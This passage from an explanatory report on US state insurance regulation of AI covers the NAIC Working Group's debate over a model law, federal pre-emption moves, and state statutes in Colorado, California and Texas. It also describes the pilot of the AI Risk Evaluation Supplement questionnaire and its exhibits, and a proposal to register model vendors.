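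The White House next tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order. On 7 December 2025 Ommen said the Working Group knew of a draft intended to eliminate them. He invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act and said that preventing state regulators from supervising the industry would harm it. President Trump signed the order four days later. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants, according to *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026). The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers.

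An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one depends on lawsuits and money. By mid-June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had used either against a state. It had also asked Congress to override state AI laws. That month a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but leave states free to regulate how people use AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*).

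Most of what the NAIC had discussed would survive a bill like that, because governance programmes, disclosures and human review all concern an insurer's use of AI. But a rule requiring vendors to test their models before selling them might not survive it.

Federal pressure gives regulators some reason to prefer an insurance law over a general one, because a state law covering AI in every industry would have a weaker claim to protection under McCarran-Ferguson. Congress could include insurance in a future bill, but its attempts so far seem to have discouraged few states. Levy reported that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 and were moving from broad laws to more targeted ones.

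### What states did without a model law

Colorado had gone furthest before the NAIC's debate began. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other traits. A regulation under that law, in effect since 14 November 2023, requires life insurers that use such data to have a governance and risk management framework. In October 2025 the state extended the regulation to private passenger auto insurers and health benefit plans.

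Conway's experience in Colorado probably explains much of his argument. The state's general AI law, as passed in 2024, treated insurers subject to the insurance rules as compliant. In August 2026 Conway told S&P Global (2026) that companies "got to stay with the regulatory body that they understood and knew". If state insurance regulators did not produce model rules, he said, "somebody else will fill that void".

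State legislatures had already begun regulating the use of AI in health insurance before the September meeting. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent licensed health professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas Senate Bill 815, which took effect in September 2025, forbids the use of an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" in utilization review, the process of deciding whether care is medically necessary. Reviewers may still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

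The Texas rule is stricter than NCOIL's draft, which would have allowed AI to contribute to a denial as long as a person made the decision. The rule is also narrower because it applies only to adverse determinations, which are findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. It therefore does not settle the question Maine's superintendent raised in August about services denied because a policy excludes them.

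These laws only partly bear out Conway's prediction. Others wrote the rules, but Texas gave its insurance commissioner the power to audit and inspect these systems, so the regulator there gained authority instead of losing it to a rival. A legislature would have had to enact an NAIC model law anyway, so by waiting the NAIC risked only its influence over the text and the chance of similar rules in each state. Even if the NAIC had started immediately in September 2025, it would have been too late to influence the California and Texas laws.

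Conway also told S&P Global that regulators broadly agreed on the need to act, citing the bulletin's adoption by half the states. But adoption is weak evidence of support for a law, as Virginia had issued the bulletin and still advised the Working Group in August 2025 to spend its time on other work.

States have kept adding their own requirements. Connecticut has proposed requiring insurers to test AI used in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 2026).

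## Testing an examination questionnaire first

The evaluation tool is a set of questionnaires that a state insurance department can send to an insurer, and departments may use all of it, part of it or none. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but by the summer of 2026 had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The new name reflects its role as an addition to the handbooks examiners already follow.

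Version 5.0, which the Working Group introduced at the end of August, has four exhibits, according to the NAIC (2026):

- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems and models by area of business and type of impact.
- In Exhibit B, it describes its AIS Program, the written governance programme that the bulletin expects, in either a narrative or a checklist.
- In Exhibit C, it gives details of its high-risk models.
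- In Exhibit D, it lists the data a model uses, such as aerial images, income or social media activity, and names the source.

Regulators can use Exhibit A to decide whether they need the other exhibits. Its 13 rows cover areas including marketing, underwriting, claims, fraud detection and reinsurance. In each row, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses, how many it introduced recently, and how many models within them have a material financial impact or a "direct consumer impact". A model has a direct consumer impact if it makes a decision about a consumer or suggests one to staff.

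The count of models that affect consumers excludes software that only supplies information. The tools that some health insurers use to pull passages from medical records would therefore add to the total number of systems but probably not to that count.

### The faulty claims model in the exhibits

Take the home insurer whose vendor-built model underestimates repair costs, and suppose its adjusters see each estimate and usually accept it. The insurer would enter the model in the claims row of Exhibit A as having a direct consumer impact. The department could also request an inventory showing what each model does and how the insurer rates its inherent risk (the risk before any controls).

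Exhibit B would expose the first weakness, because the checklist's opening question is whether the company has adopted a written AIS Program, and this insurer would have to answer no. It would also struggle with later questions about how it oversees vendors' models and tracks complaints about AI.

Exhibit C comes closest to addressing the fault. It calls for the model's limitations, the insurer's checks for drift and the date of the last test. This insurer would have no date to give, because nobody has checked the model since launch. But the insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", and a company that has never assessed a model may not think to list it as high-risk. An examiner might have to spot the model in the inventory and ask about it.

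Exhibit D would probably reveal little. The insurer would name the vendor and the types of data, but the form has no column for the data's age, so the old building prices could go unnoticed. The examiner would still need claim files to prove that the insurer had underpaid anyone. Even so, the department could have found that the programme and the tests were missing before any claimant complained.

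### From the first draft to the pilot

The Working Group released the first draft for comment on 7 July 2025, according to *A Look At NAIC's Proposed Tool For Evaluation Of Insurer AI* (Pruitt, Wilson-Bilik and Bloomstone, 2025). A second version followed in November. In comments published by the NAIC, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) complained that the schedule left too little time for "deliberate review". It wanted regulators to develop the tool more fully before testing it on companies.

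On 7 December the group met for half a day in Hollywood, Florida, with Ommen in the chair, and edited the text on screen while trade associations argued for their changes. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2025), regulators accepted many small edits and refused most of the large ones. Eight trade associations had written jointly to ask for more detail about the pilot before it began. Karin Gyger of the ACLI also wanted participation to be voluntary and free of compliance penalties. Barbara Richardson of Arizona agreed that companies should be able to opt out, but thought any amnesty should cover only problems tied to the questionnaire.

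Ten states had signed up by then. (Hilton reported ten insurance companies, but the minutes refer to states.) The group continued editing the questionnaire at two meetings in February 2026. The pilot began in March with 12 states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They include Colorado, which had argued for moving ahead with a law, and Virginia, which had argued for gaining experience with the questionnaire first.

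### How version 5.0 answered the objections

Most of the industry's objections were about scope. In December the ACLI asked regulators to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own, and to leave financial risk out of the tool. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) wanted Exhibit A to cover only high-risk uses. Regulators turned down all three requests. They reasoned that software can influence a decision without making it, that financial trouble at an insurer can harm its customers, and that an inventory limited to high-risk systems would be too incomplete.

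Version 5.0 keeps the wide scope but gives examiners more ways to narrow a request. They can cut questions that don't matter to a particular examination. They can also set a dollar threshold for material financial impact, or accept the insurer's own threshold if the insurer explains it. NAIC staff also added a definition of direct consumer impact that largely excludes back-office tools. These changes should reduce the work for many insurers, though how much depends on the examiner.

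Confidentiality was among the most important issues for APCIA's members. David Snyder told the December session that examination laws generally protect what a company hands over, but that many states give little protection to the material in a rate filing. Regulators agreed to drop the references to product reviews and form filings, and to tell departments to cite the applicable confidentiality laws. They would not cite a single model law, because not every state has adopted one.

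Version 5.0 therefore leaves confidentiality to the law of the state that sends the questionnaire. This may not satisfy Snyder. Houdek, the group's chair, said in August 2026 that some pilot states had used the questionnaire within a planned examination and others had sent it as an ad hoc inquiry. An insurer that received an ad hoc inquiry would need to know what authority the department was relying on before it could tell how well the law protected its answers.

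Insurers that operate in many states also feared having to answer the same questions repeatedly. The ACLI proposed that regulators "should" accept anything a company had submitted in the previous 12 months. Dan Bumpus and Eric Lowe of Virginia objected that the information might be out of date and that a deadline would limit regulators' judgment. Under the compromise, which remains in version 5.0, an insurer can point to an earlier submission to any state, and the regulator "may" accept it if it is still current. An insurer can also offer its existing inventory of AI systems in place of Exhibit A, but neither provision prevents a second state from asking the same questions again.

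The dispute over generalized linear models (GLMs) was more technical. Insurers have long used these statistical models to set prices. A GLM estimates how much each factor, such as a driver's age, changes the expected cost of claims. In a common form, the effects multiply. If the base cost is $500 and the model assigns a multiplier of 1.6 to young drivers and 1.2 to city addresses, a young driver in a city has an expected cost of $500 × 1.6 × 1.2, or $960. An actuary can read each multiplier directly, which is much harder with a neural network.

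An earlier draft had excluded generalised linear models (GLMs), and at the December session Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked regulators to address the inclusion of GLMs. The Working Group heard a panel of actuarial organisations on the subject in July 2026. Version 5.0 counts GLMs as machine learning but gives them their own columns in Exhibit A. According to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, a regulator who sees that a company uses nothing newer than GLMs can choose not to ask further questions.

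Listing GLMs in separate columns seems better than excluding them. A ZIP code factor can stand in for race in a GLM just as it can in a more complex model, and the GLM's simplicity only helps if somebody looks at the factors. But an insurer with hundreds of old pricing models might reasonably ask why it must count them all for a questionnaire about AI.

### What the pilot has found

The NAIC appears not to have published the number of companies in the pilot, the number that answered its survey or any totals from the exhibits. Most of what it has released concerns how the pilot worked. Houdek said in March that the states generally approached insurers based in their own state, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Regulators from the 12 states met nearly every week, and each state asked its pilot companies to complete a central survey, which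 was due to stay open until 30 September. Nicole Crockett of Florida called the process effective and credited the collaboration between states.

The revisions suggest that companies found parts of the form hard to interpret. Staff clarified the difference between an AI system and an AI model, which is the component that learns from data, and rewrote the definitions of materiality and risk assessment. They also made several implied requests explicit, including the request for a model inventory. Counts from the early months may therefore not be comparable between insurers.

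Ommen said in August that Working Group members were receiving "different responses" through the exercise, and asked Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best whether insurers were starting to put standard AI procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that AM Best heard most of its information in conversation and had seen little documentation. The most consistent answer from companies was that a human was in the loop. AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so this is one analyst's impression. It does fit the worry that insurers often describe stronger governance than they practice.

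Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process. The questionnaire doesn't include this request. In Exhibit B, insurers state whether a human takes part, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions and how they find errors. A company whose doctors approved denials in 1.2 seconds each could truthfully report that a human takes part, though a good examiner would follow up on the volume.

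Exhibit A counts generative and agentic AI models together, separately from other types. Agentic systems carry out a series of steps without a person's input at each one. Imsirovic said insurers were still mostly at an early pilot stage with agents and used them in low-stakes roles. But an insurer could greatly increase the risk without changing the model by giving it wider permissions, such as the power to issue payments. Exhibit C records the model's version and last test date, and an examiner who relied on those two entries could miss such a change.

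### The missing decision

The timetable called for a 30-day comment period on version 5.0 in September and a 14-day one on version 6.0 in October. The Working Group would then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the Fall National Meeting in Dallas. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), a tentative agenda from September, scheduled the meeting for 14–17 November and the group's one-hour session for 16 November.

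The meeting took place, and on 4 December the NAIC issued a statement, carried by Targeted News Service, objecting that media coverage of it had sensationalised "meeting and hospitality details". It is unclear whether the Working Group adopted version 7.0 there. The last documented position is Houdek's from 13 August, when the goal was still to finalise the questionnaire and adopt it at the meeting.

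The Working Group's latest public statement on a model law seems to be Ommen's remark in December 2025 that the group "may revisit" next steps after the pilot. Conway argued for model rules in August 2026, but as Colorado's commissioner and not on the group's behalf.

Some states are gathering information separately from the pilot. The NAIC (2026) noted in its pilot plan that states remained free to take other regulatory action on AI. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that California, a pilot state, was asking insurers about their use of AI and planning a public workshop.

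### What the pilot can show about the need for a law

The pilot is well suited to finding weak practices. If a third of the companies had no AIS Program, or could not say when they last tested a high-risk model, regulators would know that the bulletin had not been enough on its own. The pilot could also reveal gaps in authority, for example if an insurer refused to answer and the department had no power to compel it, or if a vendor withheld documents that the insurer needed. New Hampshire had named gaps in authority as its reason to consider legislation.

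A bad answer has no automatic consequence. Exhibit B states that its questions "are not intended to be interpreted as creating new requirements". An insurer that admits to having no AIS Program therefore gives its regulator useful information without breaking any rule. Supporters of a law could fairly cite a large number of such answers, though opponents could reply that none of them showed harm to a customer.

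The trade associations wanted a voluntary pilot. If companies could decline, the ones with the weakest controls had the most reason to do so, and good results would then be little evidence about the rest of the market. Poor results would be more informative, because they would come from companies willing to be examined.

The questionnaire covers consumer rights, the subject Kochenburger cared about most, only to a limited extent. Exhibit D could show how many insurers feed social media data into their models, and the checklist in Exhibit B includes disclosures to consumers, but no question covers whether customers can see or correct that social media data. The survey about the pilot went to companies, so it can show whether the form was burdensome but not whether policyholders understood the decisions made about them.

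Outsiders may never be able to check regulators' conclusions, because the questionnaire answers are confidential. The NAIC could largely solve this problem by publishing totals, as it did for its survey of health insurers. Daniel Mathis of Iowa told the December session that he expected a public report. Without one, regulators could decide for or against a law on evidence that neither insurers nor consumer groups had seen.

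### Registering vendors

The questionnaire collects information about vendors only from the insurers that use them. Insurers name the vendor of a model in Exhibit C and describe in Exhibit B how they oversee outside systems, but they can't report what the vendor hasn't told them. Imsirovic said that rights to test a vendor's model, or to receive notice of important updates, can be much harder to obtain than an insurer's own controls. Many insurers may also depend on the same vendor, and each sees only its own exposure.

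Regulators could look for such concentrations by comparing the vendors named in different companies' answers. This may be difficult, though, because the pilot states would not share confidential information on their calls, according to Mary Block of Vermont.

The NAIC's Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group has been working on a more direct approach, in which vendors would register with state insurance departments. The narrowed proposal of August 2026 covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. It leaves out claims models and all health insurance, where patients and providers had made the most specific complaints about AI.

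The narrower version would be easier to run. Property and casualty regulators already review many insurers' rates, so they could use information about the models behind those rates. It would also spare many vendors the cost of registering in every state where their customers do business, which could be high for a small company. But a vendor that sells one model for pricing and another for claims might have to register because of the pricing model, while regulators learned nothing about the claims model.

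A registration duty would probably need legislation in most states, because state insurance departments mainly have authority over the companies they license. Some departments might be able to require registration by regulation under their existing rating laws. If the NAIC wanted the same rules in every state, it would have to go through its model-law procedure, which it has so far avoided for AI in general. The vendor group was due to meet in Dallas on the morning of 16 November, four hours before the Working Group, but it is unclear what the vendor group decided.
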